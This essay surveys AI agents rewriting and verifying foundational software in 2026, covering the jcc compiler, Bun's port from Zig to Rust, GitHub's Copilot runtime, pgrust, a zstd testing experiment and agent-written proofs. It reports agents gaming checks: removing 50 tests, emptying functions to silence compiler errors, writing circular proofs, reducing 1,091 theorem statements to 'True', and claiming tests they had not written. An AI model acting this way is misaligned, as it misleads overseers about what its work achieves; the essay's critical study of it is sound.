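In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026), Huang, Liang and colleagues had agents write another C compiler in Rust, called jcc. The researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and barred the agents from translating LLVM's code directly. The work took 123.4 hours and cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini's compiler cost. jcc has about 220,000 lines of Rust, including comments and blank lines.

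Their agents were more tightly organised than Carlini's. Each one was responsible for a single folder and could pass parts of its work to agents in subfolders, checking their results before accepting them. Accepted code went into the project with tests and notes on how the parts fit together, and later agents started from there. People set the goals and the external tests, and started each of the two main phases.

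The finished compiler passed all 220 tests in one public suite and 32 of 36 tests from LLVM, and it could build SQLite. Huang and colleagues also ran the same 100 Csmith programs before and after a round of repairs:

| Result | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 93 |
| Wrong output | 6 | 0 |
| Didn't compile | 29 | 0 |
| Timed out, with Clang as well | 4 | 7 |

Before the repairs, 67 programs compiled and finished, and 6 of them (9%) gave the wrong output. That is somewhat better than the 14% for Carlini's compiler, but with so few programs the difference could be chance. The 93 correct results don't show how well jcc would do on new programs, because the agents had repaired the faults that these same programs exposed. Regehr's overnight runs are much stronger evidence because they kept generating new programs.

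In another of the group's experiments, agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash took over a separate compiler written by a different model, GLM 5.2. The compiler ended up passing all 1,820 tests, but the agents had removed 50 others from the original set of 1,870 and documented their reasons. Some of the 50 were helper files or had faulty expected results, while others needed features that the compiler didn't support. Some changes to the tests were justified, since 190 of the 275 failures in the first run had come from a fault in how the test program compared outputs. But removing tests for unsupported features makes a compiler look more complete than it is.

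Two of the limits from February may have eased. The cost has fallen far below what it was then. New work may also break old features less often, since jcc kept all 93 correct results through a later revision, but that was one check on one compiler. When the system that developed jcc worked on a program for drawing 3D graphics, one stretch of work fixed 39 failing test pages and broke five that had worked.

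The speed of the compiled programs remains an open question, because Huang and colleagues' main results for jcc concern correctness. They also tested it on smaller software than the Linux kernel. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far from the strongest model of late 2026, so jcc shows more about how cheap this work has become than about what the best agents can do.

A kernel from October 2026 gives some indication of how fast newer models' code can run. Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, directed Codex as it wrote Ginux, a kernel of about 139,000 lines that can run existing Linux programs. Ginux took 11 days and about $8,000 to write, and it can start the distribution Rocky Linux 10. In most of the speed tests in 虎嗅网's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), Ginux and Linux differed by between a few per cent and the high teens. That gap is much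 smaller than the one between Carlini's compiler and GCC, but a kernel doesn't have to optimise other people's programs. Kurtzer also did more than Carlini, choosing the architecture, setting many checkpoints that the work had to pass, and interpreting the faults himself.

Progress can be slower when an agent has less expert direction. *I Don't Know Rust. My AI Is Rewriting PHP in It Anyway* (ekinertac, 2026) describes an interpreter for PHP, a language many websites use, that an agent is writing in Rust. An interpreter runs a program directly instead of translating it into machine code first. The developer can't write Rust and mostly tells the agent to continue. By July the interpreter could produce a WordPress front page, but it passed only 17.4% of PHP's own 22,037 tests, and the developer expects it to reach 40–45% at most. PHP's tests are an excellent measure of the agent's progress,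 but they don't show it how to build an interpreter.

### What would count as production quality

GCC and Clang both have bugs, so a fair requirement for production quality would be that a new compiler, with optimisation switched on, miscompiles new random programs no more often than they do and produces code of about the same speed. Testers have to measure correctness and speed on the same version, because every optimisation the agents add could introduce a miscompilation. They would need to get Regehr's clean results again after the agents had closed most of the speed gap.

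Random programs would still miss many bugs. A Linux distribution like Debian contains tens of thousands of packages, many of them written in C with their own tests. Someone could build those with the new compiler, run the tests, and compare the failures with GCC's. Timing the tests would also help, because in the SQLite test the answers were right and only the time on one query suggested that something might be wrong.

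A compiler that programmers rely on must also reject invalid programs and explain what is wrong with them. The 80 rules Jones mentions would be a start. It also has to find the standard headers on an ordinary computer and include the information that debugging tools need. In February, Carlini's compiler left out this information, so a programmer whose database crashed couldn't easily have found out where. None of this is as difficult as optimisation, and agents could check most of it automatically.

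Kurtzer thinks the real obstacles for a new kernel are compatibility, hardware support, standards, a community and long-term maintenance. Most of these apply to compilers too. Some faults appear only after wide use, which a new compiler hasn't had. Its maintainers would need to show, over a few years of real use, that they can fix the faults users find without breaking what already works.

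## Can agents rewrite software already in wide use without breaking it?

Hardly anyone relied on Carlini's compiler, so its bugs did little harm. Bun, the JavaScript runtime, gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents rewrite all 535,496 lines of its Zig code in Rust.

Most of the figures come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The company benefits if the figures impress people. Outsiders have since confirmed parts of his account.

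Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, mainly on servers and programmers' own computers. It also installs packages, runs tests, and bundles a project's source files into a few that load quickly. Sumner wrote the first version in a year, before coding agents existed. Bun executes JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, the engine from Apple's Safari, and about a fifth of Bun's code is C++.

### Memory errors in Bun

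Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, who must release each block of memory the program allocates exactly once and not use it afterwards. If a block is never released, the program leaks memory. If a block is released twice or used after its release, the program may crash, or an attacker may take control of it.

Sumner lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in a single release, nearly all of them errors of this kind. One leaked about 6.5 kilobytes of memory whenever a program restored a session on an encrypted connection, so a server that did this a million times would lose about 6.5 gigabytes.

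Bun is prone to such errors because JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees memory automatically, and Zig doesn't. In another of the 13 bugs, a program used Bun to send data over the network. Bun stored the data's address before converting the program's other arguments to the types it needed. JavaScript lets an object supply its own conversion function, and that function could release the data. Bun would then send whatever was at the old address.

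The team already ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit, and Sumner says it fuzzed Bun around the clock. But those methods find a bug only when a test or fuzzer runs the faulty code, while Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before the program can run. Each block of memory in Rust has one owner, and the compiler adds the clean-up code when the owner goes out of use. In Zig, the programmer writes the clean-up wherever it is needed, and can easily forget it in error-handling code that rarely runs.

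Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules. He thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether Anthropic's new model could do it, though he didn't expect it to work.

### How the agents ported Bun

He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old design, so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. He could check it with Bun's existing tests because they are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and test Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in.

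Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Agents then went through every data structure in Bun, worked out which part of the program owned each piece of memory, and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to follow.

Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents were all working in the same folder, and two minutes into the full run, one set aside everyone's unfinished changes with a Git command, another brought them back, and a third reset the files to their last saved state. He banned those commands and split the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each.

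At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of the code worked yet. The compiler reported around 16,000 errors, which Sumner's scripts divided among the agents. Some agents removed errors by emptying the functions that caused them, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

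Two reviewing agents checked each change. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught a mistake that Rust's compiler had accepted. On Windows, Bun calls a C library to close a pipe, and the library closes it slightly later. The translated code freed the pipe's memory right after making the request, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

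The number of test files failing on the project's test servers fell from an initial 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the change, which added just over a million lines. He had checked that the tests were really running. The agents hadn't deleted or skipped any, unlike the agents that removed 50 tests from the GLM compiler.

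On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, or one for every nine lines of the original Zig code, compared with one for every 330 lines in SpecBench. The tests run 1,386,826 checks, counting a check inside a loop each time it runs. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year.

### What the port broke

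The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form, first in Zig and then in Rust:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines appear to call a function and check that it returns the expected number. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it, and `insertStale` runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler replaces with the same check in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In release builds, which users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`.

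Besides returning a number, that call added a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to refresh a web page while a programmer edits it. The release build never added the file, so some pages made with React, a popular interface library, failed to refresh. The debug build, where a developer would probably have looked first, worked correctly. Rust's plain `assert!`, which runs in every build, would have avoided the problem.

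Another regression came from text with an odd number of bytes in an encoding that uses two bytes per unit. The Zig code ignored the last byte, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program. In a third case, the Zig code processed colour markers in a message before inserting a package's name, but the Rust code processed them afterwards. The name was a clickable link ending in a hidden code that contains a backslash. That backslash kept the Rust code from recognising the colour marker right after it, so the marker's "r" was shown as text and users saw "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt".

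One regression combined an agent's mistake with an older one by Sumner's team. The agent used 64 as a placeholder for the block size in a list of file names, where the Zig code used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. At the limit, the code tried to write one place past the end of an array. The Zig version had the same bug, but projects never reached its limit. A faithful port copies existing bugs, and a small change can expose them.

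The port also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count, ranging from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. In one test, a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory with the old version and 0.6 with the new. The count of regressions is less complete than the count of fixes, because it leaves out any that users hadn't yet run into.

### What Rust's compiler can't check

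About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, where Rust allows operations that its compiler can't verify, such as following a memory address that came from C++. Sumner expects the share to fall, but Bun will always need some `unsafe` code because it depends on C and C++ libraries. The 4% figure understates the risk a little, since a mistake in one of these blocks can corrupt memory that other code uses. But when Bun was written in Zig, none of its code had the checks that Rust's compiler makes outside these blocks.

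AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) explains what moving Bun to Rust can and can't do. Its author favours the rewrite and used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "technical arbiters" for the analysis. Rust's compiler doesn't track JavaScriptCore's memory, so it can't detect that a conversion function might release data that Bun is about to send. Someone still has to know about the danger and write code that holds the data in place. Rust then ensures that Bun releases its hold afterwards.

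So Rust largely prevents the leak in the encrypted-connection code, but it prevents the network bug only if the programmer understands the problem. Both bugs were on the list that led Sumner to leave Zig.

### From the merge to a stable release

After merging the port, the team offered it only as a preview while it continued testing, and moved Claude Code to it on 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to Sumner. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found a Bun version number that the team hadn't yet released and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port was in wide use, but doesn't show how well it worked.

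Better evidence on quality comes from Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun. In the last stable Zig version, a script that exposed a known memory leak was using more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds. In the Rust preview, the same script ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at about 118 megabytes. A second fault, in which the database connection pool locked up after a pause, also disappeared. Prisma had reason to want a working Bun, but the leak already had a public bug report and a script anyone could run.

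Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. According to its release notes, it fixes over 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more tests from the test suite of Node.js, its main rival. Not all of these gains come from the port, because the notes cover every change since version 1.3. Claude Code's processor use also fell by more than half, but according to the notes, this was due to changes in garbage collection and memory allocation.

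Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues, according to Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). It also introduced new faults. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe one in the bundler, which renames variables as it combines files. The bundler sometimes gave two variables the same name, and programs that used the web framework Elysia wouldn't start. Other programs ran but calculated wrong values, so this was a miscompilation.

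That fault came from later changes, so it doesn't count against the port, but it shows that Bun's large test suite still misses serious errors. The same release fixed a bug that could close a file twice. If another file had been given the same number in the meantime, the second close would shut that file instead. Writing Bun in Rust hadn't prevented this bug, which is much like releasing memory twice.

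Some users left because of how the team had worked. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, Hulk in Public praises both languages and criticises only the development process. People who rely on a runtime can't inspect all of it, so they judge it partly by how carefully its developers seem to work. A million lines in 11 days can put them off even if the result has few bugs.

### Kelley's objections

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, admits that he hadn't thought the technology could do this. He also has an interest in the argument, since he created Zig and had long disliked how Bun's developers used it. Sumner justified merging code that people hadn't fully read by saying the test suite would catch the mistakes. Kelley's best point is that the same suite had let through all the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, which is a reason not to trust it with a million new lines.

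Part of the answer is that the tests could catch porting mistakes more easily than the original Zig bugs. Those bugs occurred mostly in unusual situations that nobody had thought to test. An agent that misunderstands a Zig function is more likely to break its ordinary behaviour, which the tests cover well. Rust's compiler and the reviewing agents also caught mistakes that the tests might have missed. But Kelley is right that the test suite wasn't sufficient, because the merged code passed it and still contained the 19 regressions.

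Sumner says he read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. Reading all the added lines once, at 300 lines an hour, would take about 3,400 hours, or 84 working weeks. LLVM requires contributors to read everything they submit, so its maintainers would have had to reject the port.

Kelley also argues that Sumner credits Rust with gains from ordinary engineering. Sumner attributes a speed increase of 2% to 5% to link-time optimisation, which optimises a program as a whole when its parts are joined, and Kelley points out that Zig has supported it throughout Bun's existence. Kelley is mostly right about size. The Linux preview shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but Sumner's own figures show that only 6.8 of those 18 megabytes came from the initial rewrite. AkitaOnRails accepts the measurements but thinks their causes are too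 mixed to show that either language is better.

Kelley says Bun's developers told him on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything, but Sumner says they fuzzed all the time. The two men may be describing different periods.

Kelley also believes developers eliminate bugs by putting in the time, whatever the language. He cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as an example. AkitaOnRails replies that making Bun's memory handling equally strict would have meant rewriting much of it anyway, and that nobody knows which route would have been cheaper. Kelley had underestimated what agents could do, so the rewrite changed the comparison between the two routes more than he allows. He also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile. His team's compiler, with about 600,000 lines of Zig, builds from scratch in 16 seconds. Sumner's post doesn't give Bun's compile time.

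A commenter on Zig's forum, in a thread also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that the $165,000 price leaves out part of the work. The commenter says a traditional rewrite would have produced code that makes full use of Rust, while Bun got Rust code structured like Zig and will have to pay again to make it idiomatic. Sumner does plan to do that gradually, so the full cost will be higher. But users could benefit from the rewrite before that work was done.

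### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual route with the runtime behind Copilot, its coding assistant. This runtime is an agent harness, not a JavaScript runtime like Bun, but it is foundational because GitHub's command-line tool, VS Code and other products run on it. The developers wanted to move it from TypeScript to Rust so that programs in six languages could include it directly. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite this large wasn't practical before agents.

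Stephen Toub led the port, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). GitHub promoted the port as the work of just one engineer and a team of agents.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub's developers replaced one component of the Copilot runtime per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. It and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) both describe the old and new code running together in the same program. If a release went wrong, the developers could look first at the few components they had just replaced. Sumner had rejected this approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new code.

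| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Method | All at once | One component at a time |
| Time | 11 days to write, 14 weeks of previews | 14.5 weeks, with releases throughout |

The two projects took almost the same time from the first day of work to a complete stable version, about 15.5 and 14.5 weeks. Bun's developers also added many features during their project, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the well-known 11-day figure covers only the part of the job that agents do fastest.

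The 128 pull requests that InfoQ counts would average more than 6,000 lines of new Rust each, far too many to review well. Jovanović notes that nobody read all of the code. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times as fast when it runs as a separate program and up to 21 times as fast when it runs inside another program, an option developers have to turn on. Both of the best-documented ports come from companies that sell the agents they used.

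Microsoft also moved the runtime of Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office work, from Python to Rust while customers were using it. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the product's code, and that nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests in one day in October. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves each engineer less than four minutes per pull request. Agents reviewed every change, and people concentrated on the riskier ones. But the team had started from scratch in January, so it was replacing code less than a year old that its own engineers had specified.

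### How pgrust found bugs in Postgres

Malis has been rebuilding Postgres, which is decades old, in Rust. He is not one of its maintainers, but he had its regression tests and could check his version's answers against the original's. When the two differ, the new program is usually wrong, but occasionally the original is.

*We should be more ambitious with the software we build* links to reports from Malis's testing of faults beyond the money and JSON ones already mentioned. These include several memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries for text search, a fault in the encryption module that makes later operations fail, and a numerical error that can make a valid index operation fail. People have used and tested Postgres heavily for many years. Luu concludes that the attempt will have improved Postgres even if pgrust never succeeds.

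These finds are good evidence of thorough testing, but weaker evidence of how safe pgrust is. Nobody has to move a database to it, while Bun's users got the Rust version when they upgraded. A database is also harder to replace than a runtime. If a new version of Bun crashes, a company can go back to the old one, but if a new database has stored wrong values, going back doesn't repair them.

### What the successful rewrites have in common

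The agents in all these projects had a working program to copy, so they could check behaviour that no specification covers, such as what to do with an odd last byte. Engineer's Codex gives this as the reason rewrites suit agents, but warns that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. Most of Bun's regressions were misses of this kind.

An old program is less useful as a reference for a rewrite without good tests that run on both the old and new versions. Many projects test internal functions directly, in the program's own language. Agents would have to translate those tests along with the code, and could make the same mistake in both. A team with such tests could first write new ones that use only the program's inputs and outputs, and check them against the old version.

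Sumner, Toub and Malis also noticed when the agents were going wrong. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says anyone repeating Bun's port needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He considers the last condition the weakest, because models are known to be good at mundane work like code migrations, and adds that simpler projects should cost less.

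It also helped that Bun's and GitHub's developers owned the software they were rewriting. They could decide when it was ready, and they will have to fix any problems. Anthropic's Claude Code was among the first products to use the new Bun, so a badly failed port would have hurt Anthropic as well as its customers. Bun's maintainers would have been right to refuse the same million lines from a stranger, who would have had no say over the release, no duty to fix it and no product depending on it.

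### Does a good rewrite mean that agents can write new foundational code?

Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, thinks sceptics understate the achievement of the Bun port when they say it was easy because the agents had an oracle, meaning a way to check whether output is correct. He thinks AI can produce highly sophisticated software for anyone who builds a way to verify it and directs the AI properly.

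Dix is right that the port was hard, but Bun's case doesn't fully support his conclusion. Sumner and his colleagues had spent five years deciding which features Bun should offer, how to divide the program into parts and where it had to be fast, and a mechanical translation keeps all those decisions.

Carlini's compiler and Bun's port each cost about 20 cents per line of Rust. Bun's port went into production within six weeks, but Carlini's compiler has a README warning against its use. Some of the difference must come from the models, since Carlini used Opus 4.6 and Sumner used the later and stronger Fable 5. But Sumner's agents could also copy a design that already ran fast, while Carlini's had to make their own, and the programs their compiler produced were slow.

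Building a program from a written standard falls between copying a program and inventing one. Luu had GPT-6 Astra implement zstd, a widely used compression format, many times. It passed all the tests in more than 99% of attempts, at about $1 each, so he had to look for harder tasks. zstd is foundational software, and a compression format is as easy to check as anything in the field, because decompressing a file should give back the original exactly.

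A new runtime with no predecessor would be much harder to check, and its designers would discover some of their mistakes only after people had built programs that depended on them. The ports provide little evidence of how well agents would handle that. They do make it easier to recover from choosing the wrong language at the start. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Willison also quotes, thinks Bun could now move to probably any language in a week or two.

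### Rewrites that fail in private

Luu believes that almost all AI rewrites are slop, yet most of the detailed accounts describe successes. This may be because teams that succeed are more likely to publish. As an invented example, suppose 100 teams try to rewrite a large program and ten succeed. If eight of those ten publish an account and only two of the 90 failures do, readers will conclude that the method works 80% of the time, when it actually works 10% of the time.

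Failed rewrites are easy to hide because they fail before anyone depends on them. If Bun's tests had still been failing after a week, Sumner could have deleted the Rust code and gone on fixing bugs in Zig, and users would not have noticed. Companies that sell coding agents have even less reason than others to publicise a failed attempt. The failures that are reported tend to come from individuals, such as the developer whose PHP interpreter passes 17.4% of PHP's tests, or from people who later succeeded, like Malis, whose first attempt at Postgres failed.

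The known cases show that agents can rewrite widely used software and break fairly little, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Researchers could estimate that by collecting every public repository that added a porting guide in 2026 and checking a year later how many of the rewrites had replaced the original. Bun's guide was on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, before its port was finished, and other teams have probably written similar ones.

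## Can agents test and prove their own code?

The agents that ported Bun and Postgres could compare their work with a working program. An agent that builds something from a written specification often has only the tests it writes itself. In September 2026 Luu published an experiment on whether simple instructions improve those tests.

The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the compression format zstd in Rust, a task taken from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages. They were given the format's specification and a list of corrections to it, but no internet access and none of the tests that would score them.

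Luu gave each agent either no further instruction, which he calls Default, or a short one such as "Use Lean 4", making 26 conditions. He added four "skills", which are files of advice that an agent can open while it works. He ran each of the 30 variants 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting, a total of 4,800 runs, and measured how many passed every hidden test.

### Naming a technique rarely helped

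Default scored well above average. Only eight of the 29 alternatives ranked higher, including "Make no mistakes", which Luu had added as a joke. Agents given that instruction behaved just like Default agents, so he attributes its higher score to chance. Chance could explain much of the ranking, and Luu warns against reading much into it. If about half of all runs passed, 30 identical instructions tried 160 times each would typically show a gap of about 16 percentage points between the best and worst.

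The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the technique they were asked for only superficially. When Luu asked for differential testing, no agent wrote two complete implementations to compare. They compared something in 135 of the 160 runs, but they tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies. Agents asked to fuzz mostly fed in random bytes, which a decoder rejects almost immediately as invalid. Only ten of the 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs.

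Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code it checks, changed the agents' behaviour more. They wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing any substantial code, which no Default agent did. But the test-driven agents passed the hidden tests less often. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that people know less about which cases will be hard before they've written the code. Luu had predicted the poor result but doubts that his reason for expecting it was right.

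Longer advice didn't reliably help either. Agents influenced by one popular testing skill, from a collection called ECC, had below-average results. The skill's overall results looked almost as good as Default's, but they included 16 agents that passed every test after opening the skill late (nine agents) or not at all (seven).

### Tests and proofs that could not fail

zstd can split compressed data into four streams, so that a decoder can work on them at the same time. A small table of lengths, the jump table, lets the decoder find where each stream starts. Suppose the streams contain AB, CD, EF and GH. A faulty decoder that reads the first stream four times produces ABABABAB instead of ABCDEFGH, and a test with this text exposes the fault. If the author of the test puts AB in all four streams, the faulty decoder gives exactly the expected answer. A decoder that swapped two streams would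 pass as well.

Agents that Luu told to use test-driven development or Verus, a tool for proving facts about Rust code, were more likely to write tests like this. Verus agents tested the jump table in 89 of 160 runs, exactly as often as Default agents, so they failed because of the quality of their tests, not the number.

Some agents made a similar mistake with the direction of the data. A zstd decoder has to read parts of the file backwards. A test that uses the bits 1001 can't detect a decoder that reads them in the wrong direction, because they are the same both ways. One agent listed the direction as a risk, worked out the right answer separately and audited its own code, but then tested the code with a palindrome.

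The proofs had the same weakness. A Verus proof shows that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions. In one run, the agent assumed that three distances were each above zero and no larger than the window, the stretch of earlier data that zstd can copy from. It then proved the same statement. Verus correctly accepted the proof, because every statement follows from itself, but the proof would hold whatever the decoder did. A useful proof would have to start from an arbitrary input file and show that the decoder's code never uses a distance outside the window.

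Other Verus proofs usually established only simple arithmetic facts in places where bugs were rare, and the agents didn't apply Verus to the Rust code that would run.

Some agents also proved properties of a calculation and then implemented it incorrectly. At one point, a zstd decoder combines two bytes by adding the first byte, 256 times the second, and 32,512. Many agents replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR, which combines two numbers digit by digit in binary. The results agree when the second byte is 0, but when the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the OR gives 32,512 instead of 32,768. Some of these agents had already used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic statements can be true, to prove properties of the correct calculation.

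### What helped, and what a better model changed

A short skill Luu wrote in a minute or two got the highest score. Its instructions were to think of likely mistakes and misreadings before writing code, and to choose inputs for which correct and incorrect code would give different results. An agent following this advice would put different text in each of the four streams. Luck may account for part of the score, and agents almost always ignored the skill's advice to recheck difficult parts in a fresh context.

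Asking agents to audit their finished code had mixed results. In 151 of 160 runs, the agent said it had found a problem and changed something, but agents often repeated their original mistake in the audit. Separate reviewing agents caught real errors in the Bun rewrite, but the 42 runs here that used a reviewer did worse than those that didn't. This may be because the agents asked for a reviewer mainly when the work was already going badly.

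The experiment measures what agents do without supervision. In his own projects, Luu looks at the first poor tests, types a few more sentences, and often gets good ones quickly. Jamie Brandon, another programmer, told him about agents that claimed to have written snapshot tests, which compare output with a saved copy, when they had written ordinary ones. On a different project, Brandon got reasonable tests of the whole program after he moved the tests into a separate package and told the agents not to change the program's public interface.

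In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Luu reports that GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, succeeded on zstd more than 99% of the time whatever instructions it was given, including test-driven development. Its tests mattered less because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. Luu then moved on to IMAP, the protocol mail programs use to read messages on a server, and Pandoc, which converts documents between many formats. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't implement IMAP effectively.

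Luu also attempts harder projects as models improve. Because models' ability to build software is growing faster than their ability to verify it, he ends up further from software that just works. The zstd result is also limited because his hidden tests cover cases that follow fairly easily from the specification, not rare ones. Luu once found a bug that corrupted data in the official zstd, even though its developers test it well.

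### What agents have proved

A machine-checked proof can rule out such rare cases. By late 2026 agents had produced proofs for several pieces of foundational software. One was lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that agents converted to the language Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a port of CompCert, a C compiler that people had already proved correct. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to prove facts about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching.

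| Software | What the agents did | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Wrote the code and the proof | Decompressing its own compressed data gives back the original | Reading ZIP archives; Lean's runtime |
| CompCert4Lean | Translated a compiler and its proof | The assembly code does only what the C program allows | The parser, assembler and linker |
| xv6 | Proved facts about an existing kernel | The console shows only permitted output for certain commands | Whether any output appears; secrecy between programs |

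### lean-zip

In a talk (de Moura, 2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, presents the main theorem in *Lean*. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the same data at every compression level. Tests can't establish this in practice because there are far too many possible inputs.

But the theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same. So it doesn't show that lean-zip saves any space or can read files that other programs compressed. Users depend on ordinary tests for those properties, and de Moura says the library passed zlib's test suite.

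*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code without telling it about the proofs. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults outside it.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, which stores an array of bytes by reserving 24 bytes plus the size of the contents. If the size given in a file is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write past the end of them. Every Lean proof about running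 code assumes the runtime is correct, so this bug affected other Lean programs too.

kirancodes compares the result with CompCert. In 2011 the developers of Csmith, the program generator Regehr later used on Carlini's compiler, found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

### A compiler that agents can speed up safely

Writing the first version of CompCert and proving it correct took about three person-years. One expert directing parallel agents translated 149,038 lines of version 3.17 to Lean from Rocq, an older proof language formerly called Coq, in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction.

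The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. The first audit found 1,091 statements that an agent had reduced to "True". Lean can prove "True" at once, and the project had compiled successfully. If the reviewers hadn't compared the statements with the originals, the compiler might have had over a thousand valid proofs that established nothing. After 11 rounds of broad review and repair, the agents completed all 4,908 proof tasks on their list.

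The finished theorem shows that whenever compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code can do only what C permits for that program. This covers every such program, including the odd ones that Regehr had to find by random testing. The theorem relies on the Lean definitions of C and of the processor being right, which Wang and colleagues checked through audits and tests instead of a proof. For example, they compared the two compilers' internal output on 18,807 programs and found no differences.

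The proof also makes it safer for agents to optimise the compiler. In Carlini's compiler, each new optimisation could introduce a miscompilation that nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean compiler's output faster, on condition that the correctness theorem still held. Across 29 small programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert. The same experiment on the Rocq version cut running time by 2.3%. The theorem still held after both attempts, but a single attempt on each version is weak evidence about which language suits agents better.

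### A kernel and its 1.6 million lines of proof

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and people wrote it with no thought of proving it correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days and under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. Even if both worked full time, that is little more than half a person-year. seL4, a kernel of similar length, took 20 person-years, though its developers proved different things about it.

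The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. That has to hold with eight processor cores running at once, and after a power cut at any moment. Similar guarantees cover several other commands.

The theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so a frozen machine would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The proof also relies on their model of the hardware. When they compared that model with an emulator, a real board and a simulated processor, they found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the modeled disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs.

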